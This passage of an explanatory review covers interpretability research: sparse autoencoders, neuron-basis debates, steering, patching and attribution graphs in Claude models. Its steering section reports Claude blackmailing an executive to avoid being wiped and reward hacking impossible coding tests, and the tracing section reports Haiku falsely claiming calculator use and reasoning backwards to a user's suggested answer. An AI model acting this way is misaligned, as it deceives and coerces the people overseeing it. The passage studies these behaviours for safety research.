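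In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of the open Pythia models with random numbers. The randomized models had learned nothing about language, yet in many settings the labels for their SAE features scored about as well as labels for the trained models' features. A random network still turns the same word into a similar activation each time, so an SAE can find a feature for a word such as "nature", and a language model can easily describe it. But in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few.

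Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. In the shuffled model they found many single-word features and others that made no sense to them, and they concluded that training had created richer structure. Heap and colleagues' results partly agree, since small randomised models scored lower than trained ones, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. A high average score therefore shows that the features are easy to describe, but researchers need other evidence that the model learned them.

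Defenders of SAEs reply that the practical tests use the wrong task. Once someone has named a concept and collected labelled examples, a probe is the natural tool for detecting it. An SAE is more useful earlier, when nobody knows what to look for. Anthropic's researchers describe starting from transcripts in which a model does something worrying and looking at which features were active. They may then use an interesting feature as a probe on other transcripts.

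This is a good answer to the Google DeepMind results, because an SAE that does worse than a probe at detecting a known concept may still help researchers discover unknown ones. It doesn't help with the gaps in coverage, because researchers can't use an SAE to discover a concept it has missed.

### Is a dictionary needed at all?

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed uninterpretable, but in 2026 several groups challenged that premise. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAE features do. They also used neurons to trace how a model reached its answers.

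The broadest challenge came in October from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. In most current models a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the essay treats each sign as a separate "pole" of the neuron. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes much apparent polysemanticity to neurons that start with one idea and extend to related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The passages that activate it most strongly would look arbitrary to someone who didn't know this history.

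Cammarata helped introduce the original evidence for superposition, which came from an image model where a car feature appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata now thinks this evidence was misread, because no later neuron uses that combination. The essay also attributes the result partly to the old model's architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer became easy to interpret.

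The 90% figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's 2023 median score of 0 for neurons because the models, tools and standard have all changed. Cammarata's standard counts small related offshoots as part of one job and gives more weight to strong activations. Cammarata also calls the number a rough guide that depends on the threshold chosen.

The companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, has firmer measurements. It stud ​ies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router in each layer sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons between them. Keeping the 320 strongest for each token and setting the rest to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Another model used these descriptions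 to judge whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

An inaccurate description of a neuron can easily pass a test on random text. The description "legal French" would separate a French contract from a cake recipe even if the neuron responded to all contracts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) argues more broadly that anticipating unexpected behaviour requires being able to interpret neurons on gibberish, on attempts to get round a model's safeguards and on patterns in the prompt that are new to the model.

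The 2.9% result also came from a single model. In late November, inneratom-ai, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reported the same kind of measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. The comparison covered four families of dense models, which have no experts:

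| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply. To explain one prediction, 286,000 neurons is a lot to deal with, even if each has a clear label. Goodfire's test also left untouched the expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. These figures don't measure how readable the neurons are, so they don't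 test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream, partly with the J-lens, a method for turning activations into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron added "John". An existing automated description, based on the texts that activated the neuron, didn't mention the name.

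In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports the claim that a neuron's effect can be simple even when its causes are varied. Neurons can still respond to unrelated topics, as the "John" neuron does, so a monitor that treated that neuron's activation as a sign of hacking would raise false alarms on text about Bible study.

The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, with no training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons thus have much the same weakness as SAE features in detecting a known concept, but using them doesn't require training a dictionary.

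Both sides may be partly right, because they mostly study different activations. Templeton and colleagues split up the residual stream, which has no neurons, while Goodfire studied neurons inside the MLPs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition probably occurs in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not among the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, researchers could read the MLPs neuron by neuron but would still need a set of directions to interpret the residual stream. An SAE could supply these directions, or the neurons could, since each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream.

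## What does changing activations reveal about their role?

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe or an SAE finds in an activation, researchers change the activation during a run and see what happens to the output.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Let *h* be an activation and *v* a direction of length 1. Steering adds a chosen amount, *α*, of the direction:

*h* → *h* + *αv*

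A negative *α* pushes the activation the other way. Ablation removes however much of the direction is already there:

*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Activation patching uses two prompts. The researcher saves an activation *a* from a run on one prompt and puts it in place of the corresponding activation *h* during a run on the other. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If an activation from the Eiffel Tower run makes the model complete the Colosseum prompt with "Paris", the component that produced it probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. Researchers can also patch along a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone:

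*h* → *h* + (*a* · *v* − *h* · *v*)*v*

In the toy model from earlier, the French direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the model answers one question in French, with the activation (2, 1, 3), and another in English, with the activation (1, −1, 4). Their projections onto *v* are 2.0 and −0.2.

| Intervention | New activation | New projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate *v* in the French run | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 |
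| Steer the English run with *α* = 2.2 | (2.32, 0.76, 4) | 2.0 |
| Patch the English run along *v* | (2.32, 0.76, 4) | 2.0 |
| Patch the whole activation in the English run | (2, 1, 3) | 2.0 |

If ablation makes the model switch to English, the French component was necessary for that French answer. If the answer stays in French, the component might still contribute when it is intact, because other parts of the model can compensate for its removal. Makelov and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which backup components became active after researchers ablated the usual one.

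If steering makes the model answer the English question in French, later layers can respond to the direction, but they may not rely on it when the model answers ordinary French questions. Patching along *v* gives the same activation as steering here only because the 2.2 added in steering is exactly the gap between the two projections. The researcher could have added 50 instead, which might give an activation that no real question produces.

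Patching the whole activation avoids unrealistic values, but it also changes the third number from 4 to 3. If the answer switches to French, the researcher knows that something in this activation caused the switch, but not whether it was the French component.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration of steering is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic briefly made available to the public in May 2024. Templeton and colleagues had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic set it far above its normal strength. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

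Templeton and colleagues steered by clamping, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe step by step. The researcher saves the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, sets one feature's strength to a fixed value *α*, rebuilds the activation and adds the saved part back. Everything except the clamped feature cancels out, leaving

*h* → *h* + (*α* − *f*)*d*

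where *f* is the feature's original strength and *d* is its direction. Clamping is therefore steering with the amount adjusted at every token.

The demonstration showed that later layers respond to the feature in a way that matches its label. It did little to explain why Claude normally answers as it does, because Claude seldom mentions the bridge.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Anthropic published a much more thorough steering study of more serious behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whether these directions affect what the model does.

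The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each one, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, without using the word or any direct synonym. They averaged the residual stream from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. An emotion's vector is the average for its stories minus the average across all the emotions. This is close to the difference of means used for simple probes. Finally, they removed from each vector the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

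Stories about desperate people tend to feature debts and evictions even when the word "desperate" is banned, so the "desperate" vector might represent those plots instead of the emotion. The same doubt applies to *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a separate study of emotion in language models that also uses texts without emotion words. To test whether their vectors represented plots, Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with various emotion vectors and asked, "What just happened?" Claude still replied that the conversation had just started, and didn't invent events from the stories.

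The vectors were active on text that fits their labels, including text that only implies the emotion. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose. The prompts differed by a single digit, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose. In other transcripts, the "surprised" vector became active when a user mentioned an attachment that wasn't there, and the "desperate" vector became active when Claude had used much of its token budget on a coding job.

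These activations mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write, whether that emotion belongs to the user, a fictional character or Claude. They don't represent a lasting mood. The activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins, had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotional content of the reply, compared with 0.59 at the end of the user's message.

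### What steering changed

Sofroniew and colleagues then steered Claude in situations designed to tempt it into misbehaving. In one, Claude plays Alex, a company's email assistant. Alex reads that it will be wiped in seven minutes and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished model too often recognised the test and didn't attempt blackmail.

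In another, Claude has to write code that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The numbers in each test list are evenly spaced, so Claude can pass by using a shortcut formula that gives wrong sums for other lists. Researchers call passing a test without doing the task "reward hacking".

Steering strengths in the study are fractions of the average length of the residual-stream vector. At a strength of 0.05, the rates were:

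| Steering | Blackmail (%) | Reward hacking on the list task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 | 100 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 | 0 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 | 100 |

The coding result held across seven impossible tasks. As the strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to +0.1, reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70%. With the "calm" vector, the rate fell from about 65% to about 10%. In the list task, steering towards "desperate" left no clear sign of emotion in Claude's writing, so a reader of the transcript could not have identified the cause. Steering away from "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters.

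Both the "happy" and the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't come simply from making Claude more negative. The "angry" vector increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, beyond which blackmail fell. Claude behaved no better at high strengths, where it told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten the executive with. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and Claude expressed fewer moral reservations.

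Steering towards pleasant emotions such as "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, and steering away from them made it harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally pushed back politely, but steering with the "loving" vector at a strength of 0.1 made it encourage the user to keep painting and call the ability a gift.

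Steering away from "desperate" cut blackmail from 22% to zero, but this doesn't show that desperation caused the original blackmail. Ablation sets a projection to zero, whereas steering subtracts a fixed amount and can push it below zero. If the French projection is 2.0, steering with *α* = −5 brings it to −3, which may have effects of its own. Claude might have stopped blackmailing because the steering added something like the opposite of desperation.

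The unsteered runs give some evidence about the vector's normal role. The researchers ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each, and the "desperate" vector tended to be more active on the versions that produced more blackmail. That fits the steering results, but six versions is a small sample, and something else about the prompts could have increased both the vector's activity and the blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues describe emotion representations as one factor among many.

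The researchers use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles a person's behaviour under an emotion and is driven by internal representations of that emotion. They say this doesn't imply subjective experience, and they leave open whether Claude has any. They also point to differences from human emotion: Claude has no body, the vectors don't maintain a steady state over time, and the same vectors also represent other people's emotions. Claude's own statements can't settle whether it has subjective experience, since steering also changed how it completed the words "I feel".

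### Why some features detect well but steer badly

An emotion vector's activity can correlate with a model's behaviour even in layers where steering with that vector has a weaker effect. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and compared its preferences with how active the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors were. The correlations were similar across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones, possibly because the model uses the emotion representations there to compare the options, and changes in later layers come too late to affect the choice.

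In work on downstream connections that Anthropic published in May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner found a similar difference between individual features of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, two features for "green" were active on the same token. The features had similar top examples, and both directly made green-related words more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

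The two features affected the answer differently because they feed into different features. The one that mattered fed into features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other fed into features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on web pages. The researchers therefore tested this second feature, which had been irrelevant to the question about grass, by asking the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

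To see whether connections could predict steering more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the score was

(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so that 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average. With only the top examples, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature directly made more likely gave 0.446, while adding the downstream features instead gave 0.381. With all three kinds of information, the score was 0.355. In a group of five, that would put the correct feature at an average rank of about 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. Connections help, then, but they're far from a reliable guide, and ten groups make a small test.

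Goel and colleagues also tested several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5 on a blackmail scenario. Only one made the model blackmail when the researchers turned it up. That feature connected to features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it.

### Could the change itself create the effect?

Steering can push activations outside the range in which the model normally works, and the output may then reflect the disturbance more than the concept. In the emotion study, this objection applies most to the preference experiment. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model on half of 64 activities at a strength of 0.5 and recalculated the activities' scores using Elo, a chess rating system. The "blissful" vector raised the scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain means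 that an activity previously chosen over another half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time.

While steering Claude, the researchers also asked it to describe the activities. With the "blissful" vector at 0.3, Claude called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it talked about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Some of the change in preference may therefore have come from Claude losing track of what the activity was.

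The blackmail and coding experiments used much smaller steering strengths. Steering at 0.05 raises the cosine similarity between the activation and the emotion vector by about 0.05 at the steered layer. In a separate set of prompts, the average similarity just before Claude's reply ranged from about −0.04 to 0.05 across the 171 emotions. So 0.05 is roughly at the high end of the normal averages, and 0.5 is about ten times as large. Individual prompts will vary more than the averages, but this objection clearly applies less to the blackmail result than to the preference result.

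A common control is to add random vectors of the same length. If they also increased blackmail, the emotion vector's direction would not explain the increase. Comparisons between emotion vectors partly serve the same purpose, since "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail while "desperate" increased it. Another set of vectors, built from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion, had little or no effect.

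Dose-response curves, which show the effect at a range of strengths, are also useful. If reward hacking rises steadily from −0.1 to +0.1, the rise probably isn't just the result of the model breaking down at one extreme. Testing a single strength can mislead. With "angry", someone who tested only a high strength would have missed the rise in blackmail at 0.025.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Even a small, targeted change can produce the expected answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen when researchers patch along one direction. Suppose that an MLP's activation has just two numbers. The first depends on the landmark in the prompt, but later layers ignore it. The second can push the answer towards "Paris", but it is zero for both landmarks:

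Eiffel Tower = (1, 0)

Colosseum = (−1, 0)

The model's answers must come from somewhere else. Suppose we instead patch along the direction *v* = (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the two numbers. The two runs' projections onto *v* are 0.71 and −0.71, so patching the Colosseum run adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) and gives (0, 1). This changes the second number from 0 to 1 and moves the answer towards "Paris". The patch has only switched on a pathway that was inactive in both runs, even though the result makes it look as though the direction stores the landmark's location.

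Patching the whole activation reveals the mistake, because it turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0), which leaves the second number at zero and doesn't change the answer. When patching part of a component changes the output but patching all of it doesn't, the partial result needs another explanation.

Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in a real language model. They trained a direction to have the largest possible effect on a task where the model works out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The direction seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it lay in an MLP layer that contributed almost nothing to the task. For the same task, they found another direction that did represent the positions, and confirmed this by examining how other parts of the model used it. They argue that the illusion is likely to be common in MLP layers and less common in the residual stream.

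The emotion vectors are less vulnerable than the misleading direction was, because they come from averages over stories rather than a search for whatever changes the answer, and because the researchers applied them to the residual stream. But a smooth dose-response curve would not rule out a dormant pathway, since the false effect could also grow steadily with the dose. In the example, adding half as much of *v* would move the second number half as far.

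### Do simpler methods steer better?

If SAE features are the concepts that a model really uses, they should be good handles for controlling it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, using sets of 500 concepts. Another language model scored each steered response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

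score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is also zero, so a model that can talk only about the bridge gets no credit.

Telling the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning (training the model further on examples). SAEs also did worse than the difference of means at steering and at detecting concepts.

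The success of prompting is a weak objection to causal claims, because a prompt changes the activations too, and developers train these models to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues were measuring control, and a poor way to control a model can still reveal something about how it works. The success of the difference of means is a stronger objection, because it is also a direction in activation space. Its better performance suggests that the SAE features chosen for these concepts were not the best directions available for controlling them.

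Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the problem lies partly in the choice of features. They matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept only features that also scored well on a measure of influence over the output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. SAE features chosen and tuned this way came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but still fell short of prompting. This is consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that features with similar descriptions can have very different effects. However, the method needs labelled examples of the concept, so it loses much of the SAE's main advantage.

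## Can the steps from prompt to answer be traced?

Steering can show that a component affects an answer, but not what produced the component or how its effect reached the output. In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following those steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic then offered to customers. Both papers rely on attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt.

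### Building an attribution graph

An SAE describes one activation at a time, so it doesn't show how an MLP turns its input into its output. A transcoder is a similar network that shows this by taking the MLP's input and predicting the MLP's output as a sum of a few learned features. Researchers can therefore replace the MLP with the transcoder.

Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens paths in the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

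A replacement model is a copy of a language model with transcoder features in place of its MLPs, and its predictions often differ from the original's. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer research model, using text where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's only half the time.

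To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore make the replacement model follow the original more closely. They run the original model on the prompt, copy its attention patterns (the weights that each token gives to earlier tokens) and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream, and hold both fixed. Then, at every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. These error terms guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

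With attention and rescaling fixed, a feature's effect on another feature's input is proportional to its own strength:

effect of *s* on *t* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

Here *a*ₛ is the strength of feature *s* on this prompt. The weight *w*ₛₜ is the sum of the effects along every route from *s* to *t* that runs through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns without passing through another feature. The effects on *t* add up to its total input, and *t* becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, a "say a capital" feature has strength 3 and a weight of 0.4 to the same feature, and an error term adds 0.3. The total input to "say Austin" is 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 3.5, and "Texas" supplies 57% of it.

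The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Each arrow between nodes represents one of these effects. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes the nodes that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

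The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress a group of features in that model, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Some features will match the predictions automatically, because the procedure holds the layers before a chosen point at values that the graph already implies. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output.

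### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. The graph contains two converging paths:

Dallas → Texas → say Austin

capital → say a capital → say Austin

It also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route and a shortcut operate together. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

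The swap test is more demanding because the model must give a specific new answer to pass. The researchers built a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and turned on the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, but they required stronger interventions when the replacement wasn't a US state, so the circuit may not work the same way for every region.

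*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, draws on a similar case to argue that a graph can show whether a model took a superficial route or one more like understanding. In that case, Haiku was asked to choose a follow-up question for a pregnant patient with several symptoms, and it chose one about visual disturbances. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for its leading diagnosis, it instead asked about decreased appetite, a sign of its second-choice diagnosis. This is good evidence that Haiku used a diagnosis as an intermediate step. But a model can take both kinds of route at once, as the Dallas graph shows.

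### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a first line of verse ending in "grab it", and Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Haiku produces one token at a time, and they expected to find that it wrote most of the line before choosing a rhyme.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". These features also influenced the word "like", which helped set up the ending. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku tended to write a different line ending in "habit".

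Steering towards another ending worked only at the line break, where the choice appeared in the graph. The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with the matching word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the words. A different method has since given similar results for Claude Opus 4.6, as described earlier.

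### Sums and stated reasoning

For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph splits into parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer and activates a feature for sums near 92. Another finds the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. That feature activates others for sums ending in 5. Combining the estimate with the last digit gives 95.

Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 changed the answer to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, which supports the idea of separate paths. The graph gets the general structure right, but it doesn't predict every digit. Adding 9 to itself in the last column would explain the 98, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for 9 are suppressed, and the model answered 91.

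The same feature for 6 and 9 appears in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Haiku predict the publication year, 1995, from the volume number and the journal's founding date. Replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku gave the method taught in schools: add the last digits, carry the 1, then add the tens. The last-digit step resembles part of the graph, but the explanation leaves out the parallel estimate of the total. Haiku learned to explain sums from text written by people and learned to do them by a separate process, so there is no strong reason for the two to match, and the omission need not be an attempt to mislead.

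Other cases involve reasoning that Haiku wrote on the way to an answer:

| Task | Haiku's written reasoning | Evidence about the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | Works from the square root of 64 | The graph contains this calculation |
| cos(23423), with no hint | Claims to use a calculator | Haiku had no calculator, and the graph shows no real calculation |
| cos(23423), with a suggested final answer | Gives 0.8, then multiplies by 5 | The graph runs backwards from the suggested answer, 4 |

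The evidence is strongest for the last case. The user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Haiku's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and in the graph, features for "4" and "divide by 5" lead to 0.8, the value that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The true cosine is about 0.755. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the user suggested a different answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to reach it, whereas in the square-root problem Haiku got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

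The evidence is weaker in the case with no hint. We don't need a graph to know that Haiku's claim about a calculator was false. The graph shows no calculation, but the transcoder might have failed to capture one. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they might find when they designed these prompts. Finding unsuspected reasoning in an ordinary transcript would be much harder.

### Prompts that give no useful graph

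Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what happened inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues warn that using this method and finding no problem would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

Error terms cause some of the failures. In one test, a user asked for a program to search for passwords and disguised the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Unusual inputs like this are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

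Standard graphs also omit inactive features, even when those features help explain an answer. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that are on by default for questions, and features for familiar people suppress them. Explaining why Haiku answered a question therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", a method that works if someone already has a suitable comparison in mind.

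Later work has mainly reduced the labour of tracing. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building and testing graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes four or five variants of a prompt, with different names or places, to help interpret the features. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and description of nodes. These tools let researchers try many more prompts, but they don't fill the gaps in a learned dictionary.

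### How closely does the replacement follow the model?

Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features in their graphs with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model. Rankings of the pairs by these two measures had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also made the same changes to the original model and to the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a single arrow in a graph is better supported than a long chain of arrows.

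Cross-layer features can also hide real steps. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter cross-layer graph is easier to read because it leaves out part of the mechanism. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found that the method uncovered interesting structure largely on its own, but also found hints that it divided the computation differently from the model.

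One way to avoid reconstruction error is to trace circuits through the model's own neurons instead of replacement features from a learned dictionary. Arora and colleagues did this with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using a grammar task in which the model has to match a verb to its subject. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb should be "does", although the nearest noun is plural.

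Their score for a circuit was how strongly the model preferred the correct verb form over the wrong one. To test a circuit, they kept its neurons as they were and set all the others to their average activations:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with all neurons averaged) / (score of the full model − score with all neurons averaged)

If the three scores were 4.6, 1 and 5, faithfulness would be 3.6 / 4, or 0.9. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness. A person could read descriptions of 100 neurons in an afternoon. But when Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and removed connections between them, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to read in a diagram.

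The researchers also repeated the Dallas example in the instruction-following version of Llama. Automatic tracing found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into the same kinds of groups that Anthropic had found. Steering changed the top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". Changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 such questions. The researchers knew which groups to look for, but the steering results make it unlikely that Anthropic's transcoder created the two-step route.

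### Explaining where the model attends

Neither method explains attention, because both hold the attention patterns fixed while measuring influence. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word instead of another.

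Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. Each attention layer contains many heads, which compute separate queries and keys. Leaving aside error and constant terms, a head's score for attending from one token to another is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *q*ᵢ × *k*ⱼ × *m*ᵢⱼ

Here *q*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* at the attending token, *k*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j* at the earlier token, and *m*ᵢⱼ depends on the head's weights. In the Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys, Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3–10% of the heads, probably because other heads compensate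 when one stops attending.

On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the attention heads responded to "correct answer" features on the option "1945". This explains more than the original graph, which showed only that "B" came from the earlier "B". But the method uses SAEs instead of transcoders, so effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear. It also explains each token's attention score separately, although softmax makes the attention each token gets depend on the other tokens' scores.

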